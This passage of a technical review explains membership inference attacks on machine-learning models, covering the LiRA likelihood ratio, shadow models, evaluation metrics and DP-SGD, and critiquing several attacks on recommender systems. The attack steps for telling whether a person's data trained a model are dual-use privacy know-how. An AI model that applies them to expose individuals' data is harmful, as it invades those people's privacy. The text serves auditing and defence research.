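# Membership inference against recommender, segmentation, speech and industrial IoT models

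## How membership inference works and how its success is measured

Membership inference is a privacy attack on machine-learning models in which the attacker holds a piece of data, such as a hospital record, photograph or voice recording, and tries to find out whether a particular model trained on it. The answer can itself be private. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with one disease, where learning that a patient's record was in the training set may reveal that the patient has the disease. The idea came from genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 how to detect one person's DNA in a complex mixture. Researchers now also run the attack on their own models to audit how much those models reveal about individual training examples.

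The model under attack is called the target model. Its training data are members, and all other data are non-members. Researchers developed the methods below on classifiers, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. They usually assumed black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs to the target model and read its outputs but cannot inspect its parameters. Recommender systems, segmentation models, speech models and models of meter readings produce other kinds of output, so attackers have had to rework the methods for them.

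### The membership game

The standard definition takes the form of a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads the challenger picks an example at random from the training set, and on tails draws a fresh example from the same population.
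3. The attacker receives the example and its true label, but not the result of the toss.
4. The attacker may query the model and may draw more data from the population, and then guesses "member" or "non-member".

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures success as the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attacker calls members minus the share of non-members the attacker calls members. Random guessing wins half the games and has an advantage of 0, while a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. The paper also explains why members and non-members must come from the same population, a condition many published experiments break. When the condition holds, the example alone gives no information about whether it is a member, so any advantage has to come from the model.

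### Why overfitting leaves a trace

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each of which lowers the loss, a measure of error, on some of the training examples. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on other data only to the extent that the model learns something general. A model that does much better on its training data than on fresh data has overfitted, and the attacker looks for this difference.

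Yeom and colleagues analyze an attacker who guesses "member" when the classifier gets an example right and "non-member" when it gets it wrong. This attacker's advantage equals the model's error on fresh data minus its error on the training data. A classifier that is right on all its training data and on 90% of fresh data therefore gives the attacker an advantage of 0.10, enough to win 55% of the games.

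A model's confidence often differs much more between training examples and other examples than its error rate does, so errors are a cruder signal of membership. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The average loss was 71 times higher on photographs outside the training set than on those in it, even though average accuracy was 93.6% and 99.9% respectively, a gap that suggests only mild overfitting.

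Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure that hides coded answers in a model, so that a partner with the right keys can recover membership almost perfectly, yet the model generalises nearly as well as one trained normally. That procedure is contrived, but ordinary models can also be easier to attack despite generalising better. When Carlini and colleagues allowed very few non-members to be wrongly labelled as members, their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than their models of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, although the CIFAR-10 models generalised better. A model can have a small average gap between training and test performance and still strongly memorise a few examples.

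### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack computes the target model's loss on an example and predicts "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained by Carlini and colleagues, this was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack can therefore rule out membership but cannot reliably identify members, because an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

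Shokri and colleagues had earlier used a different method, based on shadow models. The attacker gathers or synthesises data that resemble the target's training data, and trains several shadow models on them to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which examples each shadow model trained on, they can label its outputs "in" or "out". They then train a separate attack classifier for each class to tell the two sorts of output apart, and apply it to the target model's output on the example in question. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively. This was the founding result, though later attacks use shadow models more effectively.

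That later use is calibration, which corrects the signal for how hard the example is. In the version of Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, the attacker computes

calibrated score = (score on the target model) − (average score on the shadow models),

where the score is any membership signal, that is, any measurable quantity that tends to differ between members and non-members, such as the negative loss. An easy non-member scores high on the target but equally high on models that never trained on it, so the difference is close to zero. A hard member may have only a middling score on the target, yet one well above what the shadow models reach.

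The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues, compares the target with whole distributions instead of an average. For each example the attacker trains many shadow models, half with the example in the training set (IN models) and half without it (OUT models). The attacker records the confidence p that each model gives to the correct class and rescales it as

φ = log( p / (1 − p) ),

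because the rescaled values follow a bell curve fairly closely and the raw ones do not. The IN values then yield a mean μ_in and a variance σ²_in, and the OUT values yield μ_out and σ²_out. Finally the attacker queries the target model, obtains its value φ_obs, and computes

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a normal curve with that mean and variance. A large Λ means that the target behaves more like a model that trained on the example. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test finds more members at a given rate of false accusations than one that thresholds the true likelihood ratio. LiRA approximates that ratio using a single number from each model.

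Two invented photographs show how this differs from a loss threshold, assuming a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The first is hard to classify. OUT models average 1, IN models average 3, and the target model gives 3, a confidence of about 95%. The ratio is about 7.4, which is fair evidence of membership. The second is easy to classify. OUT models average 6, IN models average 6.2, and the target gives 6.2, a confidence of 99.8%. The ratio is 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. A loss threshold would still rank the second photograph as the more likely member, because the target is more confident on it.

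To train IN models, the attacker must know in advance which examples will be tested for membership. An offline variant removes this requirement by training only OUT models and measuring how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the example were a non-member. Both versions of LiRA need the model's confidence in a correct class, which a forecasting model, for example, does not produce.

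Newer attacks mainly reduce the computation needed. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), Du, Chen and colleagues train 10 models to copy the target's outputs instead of training 256 independent shadow models. Their attack finds more members at low false-positive rates with under 5% of the computation. Another recent attack, RMIA, compares the example with many others from the population. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), RMIA comes close to LiRA's power with far fewer shadow models.

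### Measuring success

All these attacks produce a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which to say "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. The area under the curve (AUC) of TPR plotted against FPR summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

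Carlini and colleagues object to such averages with a comparison of two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and tosses a coin for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time on everyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first attack harms anybody in particular. Carlini and colleagues therefore report TPR at low FPR, the share of members found when the threshold wrongly accuses only a small fixed share of non-members, such as 0.1%. Their comparison of attacks under equal conditions, which also uses the hundred-class collection CIFAR-100, shows how much the choice of measure matters:

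| Attack | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, accuracy (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models with attack classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| Calibrated loss | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

By accuracy, the first three attacks are indistinguishable.

These figures depend heavily on how the target model was trained. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, LiRA identified 10.3% of CIFAR-10 members at 0.1% FPR. That share fell to 2.7% when they added stronger measures against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet. Both changes together made the models slightly more accurate. But a poor result for one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that three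 leading attacks, set to the same FPR, identified largely different members of one training set. Combining attacks raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR fivefold over the best single attack.

Even a low FPR can mislead if members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members, and an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%. Of the 100 members, the attack finds 10. Of the 9,900 non-members, it accuses 99. Only 10 of the 109 accusations are right, about 9%. In general, if π is the share of members among the candidates,

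precision = π·TPR / ( π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR ).

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the usual arrangement in experiments, the same attack would have a precision of 91%.

A real attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing the target's members, and Jebreel and Sánchez measured the effect of this. For the CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting, they used shadow models to set thresholds aimed at an FPR of 0.001%, but the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between target models. LiRA's precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. Such precision would justify investigating a named person further, but it is weak support for a firm claim.

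### The unit of membership, and what aggregation adds

In a table with one row per patient, an "example" in the game is clearly a row. For other data, researchers must choose the unit of membership, which is the thing whose membership is in question. It may be a record, a single interaction with a shop, an image, a recording, a speaker or a user. A record-level attack concerns one training example, while a user-level attack concerns a person who may have contributed many. For voices, a user-level attack is usually called speaker-level.

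The choice matters because combining many weak signals can produce a strong one. Suppose a signal follows a bell curve of the same width for members and non-members, and the members' average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. For one record, the AUC is Φ(0.2/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.56, barely better than chance. Now suppose the attacker has 100 records from one person, knows that either all or none of them were in the training set, and averages the signal. If the records are independent, averaging shrinks the spread by a factor of √100 = 10 but leaves the difference between members and non-members unchanged. That difference is now 2 standard deviations, so the AUC rises to Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR rises from 1.7% to 37%.

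Records from one person are seldom independent. A speaker's recordings share a microphone and an accent, and one hour of electricity use resembles the next. If every pair of records has correlation ρ, the variance of an average of n records is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single record. This factor never falls below ρ, however many records are averaged. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 records gives an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.92 if the records were independent, and adding more records barely raises it.

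Attacks can also aggregate signals within a single example, combining many weak signals into one decision. LiRA does this by querying the target model with shifted and mirrored copies of a photograph. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) merges several output signals into one score with a test that allows for dependence among them.

Results at one level therefore do not carry over to another. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, estimates that a claim about an individual document requires more than ten times as much evidence as a claim about a collection. It proposes that papers making claims about single documents should report TPR at low FPR and precision at a stated share of members, and that papers reporting only AUC should describe their result as one about collections.

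### Distribution shift and blind baselines

Averaging makes any consistent difference between two groups easier to detect, including differences that the model did not cause. For example, a hospital might train a model on chest X-rays from before 2022. A researcher uses some of these as members and X-rays from 2024 as non-members. In between, the hospital bought a new scanner that leaves a slightly darker border. The researcher's attack reaches an AUC of 0.95, but so does a rule that checks only the darkness of the border and never queries the model. The attack's high AUC could therefore come from the change of scanner rather than from severe memorisation.

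A distribution shift is a systematic difference between members and non-members that exists before any model is trained. A blind baseline can detect this shift. It is a classifier that guesses membership from the data alone, without access to the target model. In the membership game, its AUC is 0.5 because members and non-members are drawn from the same distribution. If the baseline does as well as the attack, the experiment is not evidence that the model leaks anything, or that it is safe. The cleanest remedy is to split one pool of data at random before training, by person if the unit is a person.

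This fault is common. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the best reported attack on each of eight published test sets for large text and image models without using a model. Researchers have since run similar checks on audio language models. Where no random split exists, experimenters can still estimate the size of the problem. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the attack on a substitute model that trained on none of the data, and counts only the excess over that result as a sign of membership.

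### Training with a guarantee

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is a training method that limits membership inference. The method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) computes the gradient, the proposed change to the parameters, separately for each example. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the gradients, and adds random noise. This bounds how much any one example can affect the finished model. The number ε expresses the bound, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The TPR of any attack can be at most e^ε times its FPR, plus a very small allowance. At ε = 1, an attack with an FPR of 1% finds at most about 2.7% of members. DP-SGD requires extra computation and usually makes the model less accurate.

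The guarantee covers whatever unit the training procedure clips, and a guarantee per record is weaker than one per user. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) gives the example of blood pressure data, where protection per record hides any single reading but may still allow an estimate of the patient's average. For a person with 100 records, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per record becomes, in the worst case, ε = 10 for the person, which gives very little protection.

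For every experiment, whatever the kind of model, readers therefore need to know what the unit of membership is, what the attacker sees (a probability, a label, a ranked list, a transcript, or something from inside the model), and how the experimenters chose the non-members.

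## Recommenders based on collaborative filtering

A recommender system picks items, such as films, songs or products, that a user is likely to want. Collaborative filtering, the classic method, predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar tastes, and needs no description of the items. The system trains on records of who bought, played or rated what, and these records can reveal a lot about a person.

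Most services show users only a ranked list of recommended items, so an attacker gets no probability for a correct class and cannot directly apply a loss threshold or LiRA. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, developed the first attack on recommenders that works from the list alone. The unit of membership is a user. The attacker knows which items the user has bought or rated, sees the ranked list recommended to that user, and tries to infer whether the recommender was trained on that history. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could also run the attack on themselves to check whether a service has used their data. This is easier than attacking someone else, because an outsider would normally need access to the user's account to see the list.

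### Turning two lists of items into a signal

The attack relies on the expectation that a recommender will suggest items resembling a user's history if it trained on that history. To measure resemblance, the attacker represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers that places similar items near each other. There are three steps:

1. The attacker gathers ratings of the same items by many other users and arranges them in a matrix M, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Matrix factorisation then finds two smaller matrices, U for users and V for items, whose product UVᵀ is as close as possible to M. Each row of V is the vector of one item, and items that the same people like get similar vectors. The attacker discards U, because the users in it need not include the person under attack.
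2. For each user, the attacker averages the vectors of the items in the history, averages the vectors of the recommended items, and subtracts: z = (centre of history) − (centre of recommendations).
3. The attacker trains a shadow recommender, computes z for its members and non-members, and trains a small neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units to tell them apart. Given the z of a user of the target recommender, this network returns a probability of membership.

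A plain average in the second step ignores the order of the list, although the recommender ranks the top items as most likely to appeal. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted average, in which the item in position i of a list of k items has the weight (k − i + 1)/(1 + 2 + … + k). In a list of three, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weighting noticeably improved the attack.

As an invented example, suppose each item's vector has two numbers, which happen to reflect its appeal to jazz listeners and to pop listeners. A user's past items centre on (0.9, 0.1). If the recommender trained on this history, its recommendations might centre on (0.8, 0.2). The difference between the two centres, z, is then (0.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.14. If the recommender did not train on the history and the service offers its most popular items, which centre on (0.3, 0.7), z is (0.6, −0.6) and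 the distance is 0.85. A non-member with mainstream tastes is harder to recognise. If their history centres on (0.35, 0.65), the same popular items are only 0.07 away, and the attacker would probably mistake them for a member.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could obtain the item vectors. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) calls access to so many users' interactions a very strong assumption. In their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the requirement mild because platforms publish their catalogues. But a catalogue does not contain ratings, so it would help only an attacker who could build vectors from item descriptions.

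### Results with matching and mismatched shadow recommenders

Zhang and colleagues used three datasets: Amazon Digital Music (product reviews), Lastfm-2k (from a music service) and MovieLens-1M (about a million film ratings by 6,040 users). They dropped users with fewer than 20 interactions and divided each dataset into separate parts for the target recommender, the shadow recommender and the item vectors. They tested three algorithms. Item-based collaborative filtering recommends items similar to those in the user's history. A latent factor model learns a vector for every user and item, and recommends the items whose vectors best match the user's. Neural collaborative filtering also learns user and item vectors, but combines them with a neural network. Members received 100 recommendations each.

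The table gives the AUC for each combination, with target and shadow data always from the same dataset.

| Dataset and target algorithm | Item-based shadow | Latent factor shadow | Neural shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Digital Music, item-based | 0.926 | 0.843 | 0.513 |
| Amazon Digital Music, latent factor | 0.885 | 0.775 | 0.494 |
| Amazon Digital Music, neural | 0.750 | 0.554 | 0.987 |
| Lastfm-2k, item-based | 0.939 | 0.732 | 0.827 |
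| Lastfm-2k, latent factor | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.809 |
| Lastfm-2k, neural | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.976 |
| MovieLens-1M, latent factor | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
| MovieLens-1M, neural | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.998 |

When the attacker knows which algorithm the recommender uses, the attack on item-based and neural recommenders is close to perfect on MovieLens-1M and strong on other datasets. For example, it reaches an AUC of 0.987 against neural collaborative filtering on Amazon Digital Music. If the attacker assumes the wrong algorithm, the results range from nearly as good to no better than chance.

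Two of the main comparisons in the paper's introduction need correcting against this table. The first is that the AUC for an item-based target on Lastfm-2k falls from 0.929 to 0.827 when the shadow is neural, but the starting value in the table is 0.939. The second is that a mismatched shadow raises the AUC on MovieLens-1M from 0.871 to 0.931, but 0.871 is for a latent factor target and 0.931 is for an item-based one. For the item-based target, the mismatch lowers the AUC from 0.998 to 0.931.

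A shadow model that uses a different algorithm from the target sometimes improves the attack, but only against latent factor models. On Amazon Digital Music, the attack on a latent factor target scores 0.885 with an item-based shadow and 0.775 with a latent factor shadow. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on latent factor targets to the models' complexity, which makes them hard to imitate. The shadow was also a worse recommender than the target on this dataset. Its 100 recommendations included an item the user had chosen in 11.9% of cases, compared with 20.4% for the target.

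The attack weakens quickly when the attacker sees or knows less. For the item-based target on MovieLens-1M, shortening the recommendation list from 100 items to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764. For latent factor models on Lastfm-2k, removing 30% of the shadow data lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.633. When the attacker had both the wrong dataset and the wrong algorithm, one attack on an item-based recommender reached an AUC of only 0.608 and another reached 0.547. The paper reports only AUC, not TPR at low FPR.

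### Attacks that need less knowledge of the target

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tried to improve the attack when the attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the data. They identified two sources of error. The shadow recommender produces different z vectors from the target, so a network trained on the shadow's vectors may fail on the target's. The attacker's item vectors also differ from the target's, so every z is an estimate.

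For the first error, they add an encoder, a neural network that rewrites each z in two parts. One part is meant to capture what shadow and target have in common and the other what is peculiar to each. The encoder trains on vectors from both recommenders, though without the membership labels of the target's users. For the second error, they weight each vector by an estimate of how reliable it is. The ideal weight would be

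weight = (attack network's loss on the true z) / (attack network's loss on the estimated z).

The attacker knows neither the true z nor, for users of the target, the label needed to compute a loss. The method therefore trains the encoder and attack network with the current weights, uses their outputs in place of the missing values, updates the weights, and repeats.

Debiasing raises the attack's AUC from 0.608 to 0.980 when the shadow model is a latent factor recommender on MovieLens-1M and the target is an item-based recommender on Amazon Digital Music. Wang and colleagues report that the debiased attack's AUC is above 0.8 in more than 80% of the settings for general recommenders, while the original attack's is below 0.7 in more than 60% of them. They also replaced the factorised ratings with vectors that a small language model computed from film descriptions. The debiased attack then scored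 between 0.77 and 0.98 in four MovieLens settings, so an attacker does not always need other people's ratings.

Almost all of the gain comes from the weights. In four settings where the original attack had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.53, adding the encoder alone raised it by less than 0.03, while adding both the encoder and the weights raised it above 0.99. Since the weighting step uses the network's predictions about the target's users, it can probably adapt to the groups those users fall into. These groups should be easy to find if all non-members receive the same list, as they also did in this experiment.

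Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, dispense with the shadow recommender and the attack network. Their attacker opens a new account with no history and takes the list it receives as the service's popular items. The attacker then computes the centres of three sets of items: the popular items, the target user's history, and the target user's recommendations. The decision depends on two distances:

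- α₁, from the recommendations to the popular items;
- α₂, from the recommendations to the history.

If α₁ is greater than α₂, the list is closer to the user's history than to the popular items, and the attacker classifies the user as a member.

For the jazz listener in the earlier example, a personalised list at (0.8, 0.2) gives α₁ = 0.71 and α₂ = 0.14, so the attacker predicts "member". The popular list gives α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 0.85, so the attacker predicts "non-member". The attacker also correctly classifies the mainstream non-member whom the earlier attack misclassified, because α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 0.07. However, this attack misses members whose lists contain many popular items. If the jazz listener is a member but receives a list centred on (0.5, 0.5), α₁ is 0.28 and α₂ is 0.57, so the attacker wrongly predicts "non-member".

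The results for the two collaborative filtering algorithms show the same pattern, in which few non-members are wrongly labelled as members and the number of missed members varies. Amazon Beauty contains reviews of beauty products, and Ta-feng contains supermarket purchases. The last column gives the best accuracy either older attack achieved with the mismatched shadows Chi and colleagues tried.

| Target algorithm and dataset | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Best older attack, accuracy |
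|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based, MovieLens-1M | 79.3% | 61.1% | 2.5% | 58.2% |
| Item-based, Amazon Beauty | 81.5% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Item-based, Ta-feng | 98.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Neural, MovieLens-1M | 96.8% | 96.0% | 2.5% | 50.2% |
| Neural, Amazon Beauty | 62.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Neural, Ta-feng | 85.6% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 94.7% |

The shadow-free attack is the most accurate in all but one of these settings. It is also much faster, taking 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 129 seconds for the 2021 attack and 9,760 seconds for debiased learning.

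### Memorisation or a rule for new users

All three studies assume that the service gives members personalised lists from the trained recommender and gives non-members the most popular items, which are chosen without the recommender. The attacker is therefore comparing the outputs of two different algorithms, and could tell them apart even if the recommender had memorised nothing about any individual.

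A blind baseline can detect distribution shifts, but it would miss this difference. Wang and colleagues divided users into members and non-members at random, so the two groups' histories should look alike. The difference arises afterwards, when the service applies a different rule to each group.

Several results suggest that this rule accounts for most of the attacks' success. Zhang and colleagues explain their results partly by "the different recommendation methods for members and non-members". Their neural recommender performed poorly on Amazon Digital Music, where its 100 suggestions included an item the user actually chose in only 12.3% of cases, yet the attack on it reached 0.987. They also replaced the trained attack network with K-means, a standard method that clusters points without labels. It scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on Lastfm-2k and MovieLens-1M, so the target's users fall to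 some extent into two groups that can be found without labels.

The shadow-free attack had a false-positive rate of zero on Amazon Beauty and Ta-feng for all five recommenders that Chi and colleagues tested. One would expect this if non-members receive the same list as the empty account, because α₁ is then exactly 0 and the attacker can never classify them as members. In that case, an attacker could simply check whether a user's list differs from the empty account's. This requires no item vectors or knowledge of the user's history, and would presumably find more members than the 24.1% found in the hardest setting above.

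Overfitting does not seem to be necessary either, although Wang and colleagues name it as the main reason such attacks succeed. In the 2024 study, the shadow-free attack was right 80.8% of the time against BERT4Rec, a sequential recommender whose score on a standard measure of ranking quality was almost the same for training data (0.983) as for test data (0.981).

The attacks may still reveal something private. If a service does treat new users this way, a personalised list shows that it holds data on the person, which may be what a user running an audit wants to know. But the result is weak evidence of what the recommender memorised, and it would not apply to a service that treats new users differently. The attacks would also fail for someone whose history the service uses to make recommendations but leaves out of training.

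Latent factor and neural models need a special rule for newcomers because they learn a separate vector for each user in the training data and have none for anyone else. Item-based filtering instead compares items with one another and then looks up those similar to the user's history, so it could process a non-member's history in the same way as a member's. A fair test of the 0.998 AUC on MovieLens-1M would process both groups' histories this way. One person's ratings usually change the similarities between items very little, so the AUC would probably be much lower.

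Suppose the recommender did not train on the jazz listener's history but can still use it to make recommendations, and has learned from other jazz fans. Its list might centre on (0.78, 0.22), a distance of 0.17 from the history, while a member's list was 0.14 away. Only the difference of 0.03 would reflect membership, compared with 0.71 when the non-member gets popular items. These numbers are invented, and none of the three studies measured the real ones, because none gave non-members a personalised list. In their survey, He and colleagues also point out that two users with similar interests may get similar lists even if only one was in the training data, so a close match between list and history need not indicate membership.

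### Popularity Randomization

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence called Popularity Randomization. Normally, every non-member gets the same 100 most popular items. The defence instead gives each non-member a random 10% of the 1,000 most popular items, so non-members' lists differ from one another and their z vectors are less tightly clustered.

The AUC fell in relative terms by more than 12% for item-based targets, 33% for latent factor targets and 41% for neural targets. On Amazon Digital Music it went from 0.926 to 0.812 for the item-based recommender and from 0.987 to 0.576 for the neural one. For latent factor models it fell to 0.513, 0.501 and 0.500 on the three datasets, essentially chance. Debiased learning also lost accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested it against the defence, but it still did better than the original attack.

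The defence also tests the central assumption, because it leaves the trained recommender and every member's list unchanged. If members' lists carried a strong trace of training, an attacker should still be able to recognise it. For latent factor models the attacker could not, which suggests that the earlier success came almost entirely from the uniform lists of non-members. The 0.812 for the item-based recommender is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm's simplicity, which makes it easy to imitate. Item-based lists could equally stay so close to a user's history that they look unlike any selection of popular items, random or not.

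Recommendation quality dropped only slightly, by 2% for the item-based recommender on MovieLens-1M, for example. But only non-members get worse recommendations, and they are often new users the service wants to impress. MovieLens-1M has 3,706 films, so a pool of 1,000 is more than a quarter of the catalogue, and a new user might be shown the 900th most popular film instead of the tenth.

The defence may also fail if the service draws a new random list at each visit, because an attacker who looks twice could recognise non-members by how much their lists change. Keeping one random list per user would avoid this. More fundamentally, the defence lacks the kind of guarantee DP-SGD provides, since it does not limit how much the recommender learns about any member. He and colleagues also question its practical value, because many current systems already personalise recommendations for people outside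 the training data and so may have no popular lists to randomise.

### When non-members also receive personalised lists

Hybrid recommenders allow a partial test, because they use a single algorithm for everyone. They combine a vector summarising the user's history with attributes such as age, gender and occupation, and can rely on the attributes alone when a user has no history. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, ran the earlier attacks against two hybrid systems, DropoutNet and Heater, on two MovieLens datasets. The 2021 attack was right between 49% and 55% of the time, and debiased learning between 50% and 51%. Chi, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks had worked mainly because the recommenders they targeted used two algorithms.

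The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment does not isolate the cause. The shadow recommenders used a different algorithm from the target and trained on job recommendations instead of films. In the 2024 study, mismatches of this kind had already reduced the 2021 attack to about 50% accuracy against several MovieLens recommenders, even though non-members there received popular items. Accuracy also understates how well the attack could distinguish members. With the threshold set to an FPR of 1%, the 2021 attack still found 21% to 25% of members in three of the four settings, where random guessing would find 1%. Some of the failure therefore comes from the threshold the attack network used to separate members from non-members.

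The 2025 paper also adapts the shadow-free attack. In place of the popular items, the attacker uses a reference list, which the recommender produces from the target user's attributes without the history. The score is

ρ = (distance from recommendations to history) / (distance from recommendations to reference list),

and a value below 1 means "member". If the jazz listener's attributes alone would produce a list centred on (0.6, 0.4), the personalised list at (0.8, 0.2) gives ρ = 0.14/0.28 = 0.5. This attack was right between 75% and 93% of the time, and at an FPR of 1% it found between 56% and 99.8% of members.

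These results are much stronger, but they could have a similar explanation to the earlier ones. The recommender takes the summary vector as input rather than the history itself, and the paper does not make clear how non-members' vectors were obtained. If those vectors were empty or less informative, non-members' lists would become more similar to the reference list and ρ would rise, whether or not the recommender had memorised any member's data. A cleaner comparison would compute the vectors for both groups in the same way, with item vectors held fixed. This is easier with recommenders that take any user's history as input.

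The clearest sign that collaborative filtering models do memorise comes from *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025), which gives the attacker more access. *RecPS* attacks single interactions, such as one user's rating of one film, and assumes that the attacker sees the predicted probability p that the user will interact with the item. It adapts the offline version of LiRA by replacing the confidence in the correct class with q = |2p − 1|, which measures certainty from 0 (p = 0.5) to 1 (p = 0 or 1). After LiRA's usual rescaling, p = 0.98 gives 3.2 and p = 0.6 gives −1.4.

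The attack reached an AUC above 0.9 on MovieLens-1M and about 0.99 on two Amazon datasets when tested against neural collaborative filtering and LightGCN, a recommender that treats users and items as a network of links. It uses the model's own scores for individual interactions, and the shadow models' non-members are real interactions left out at random, so it doesn't rely on the rule about popular items. The attack needs those scores, which an outsider who sees only a ranked list doesn't have, and around 500 shadow models with the same architecture as the target. He and colleagues intend it for service owners who want to measure the risk to their users.

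## Sequential, federated and language-model recommenders

Many current recommenders take a user's history as input for each recommendation, so they can personalise a list for someone whose data they never trained on. Chi and colleagues suggest the example of an existing user who has opted out. An attacker on such a system cannot count on non-members getting the same popular items, and needs a signal that distinguishes members from non-members even when their lists are equally personalised.

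### The order of a history

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the items before it, in order. During training, the model typically receives the start of a history and learns to give a high probability to the item that actually came next, and this repeats along the history. For a history of items i₁, …, iₙ, an attacker who could see the probabilities would therefore have n − 1 small tests to average:

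s = [ log p(i₂ | i₁) + log p(i₃ | i₁, i₂) + … + log p(iₙ | i₁, …, iₙ₋₁) ] / (n − 1).

The order of items makes a user's history more distinctive. Many people have seen the same ten famous films, but ten films can be watched in about 3.6 million orders. Some of the order is still predictable, because most people watch a sequel after the original. A high predicted probability for the sequel is therefore weak evidence of membership, and the attacker would still need to calibrate for how predictable the sequence is.

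A recommender that gives the most weight to recent items tends to be harder to attack, because a member and a non-member with the same last few purchases get similar recommendations. To test older parts of a history, the attacker would have to submit shortened versions of it, for example by replaying them in a new account.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, get round the lack of probabilities in a ranked list by building a copy of the recommender. He and colleagues describe the method, ME-MIA, in their survey:

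1. The attacker submits histories to the target and records the ranked lists.
2. They train a surrogate, a sequential model of their own, to return the same items in the same order.
3. They take the surrogate's scores, ranks and item similarities as membership signals.
4. The target's lists do not show who was a member, so the attacker also trains a shadow model with known members and uses it to train a classifier on these signals.

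The surrogate can combine evidence from many lists and score items that never appeared on them, but it cannot contain more information about membership than the lists it was built from. An attacker with few histories can make more by swapping items for similar ones. If the attacker has none, they can generate histories item by item, although the survey reports that this makes the attack less effective.

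ME-MIA is designed for recommenders that personalise lists for non-members as well as members. Wang and colleagues had already attacked sequential recommenders, but in their setup non-members were recommended popular items, so their results are weak evidence of how much the order of a user's interactions adds to the attack.

### Single interactions and federated training

An interaction-level attack tests whether one event, such as a user's click on an item, was in the training data. This can reveal more than a user-level attack. Against a pharmacy's recommender, a user-level attack can reveal that someone is a customer, while an interaction-level attack can reveal a purchase that may point to an illness.

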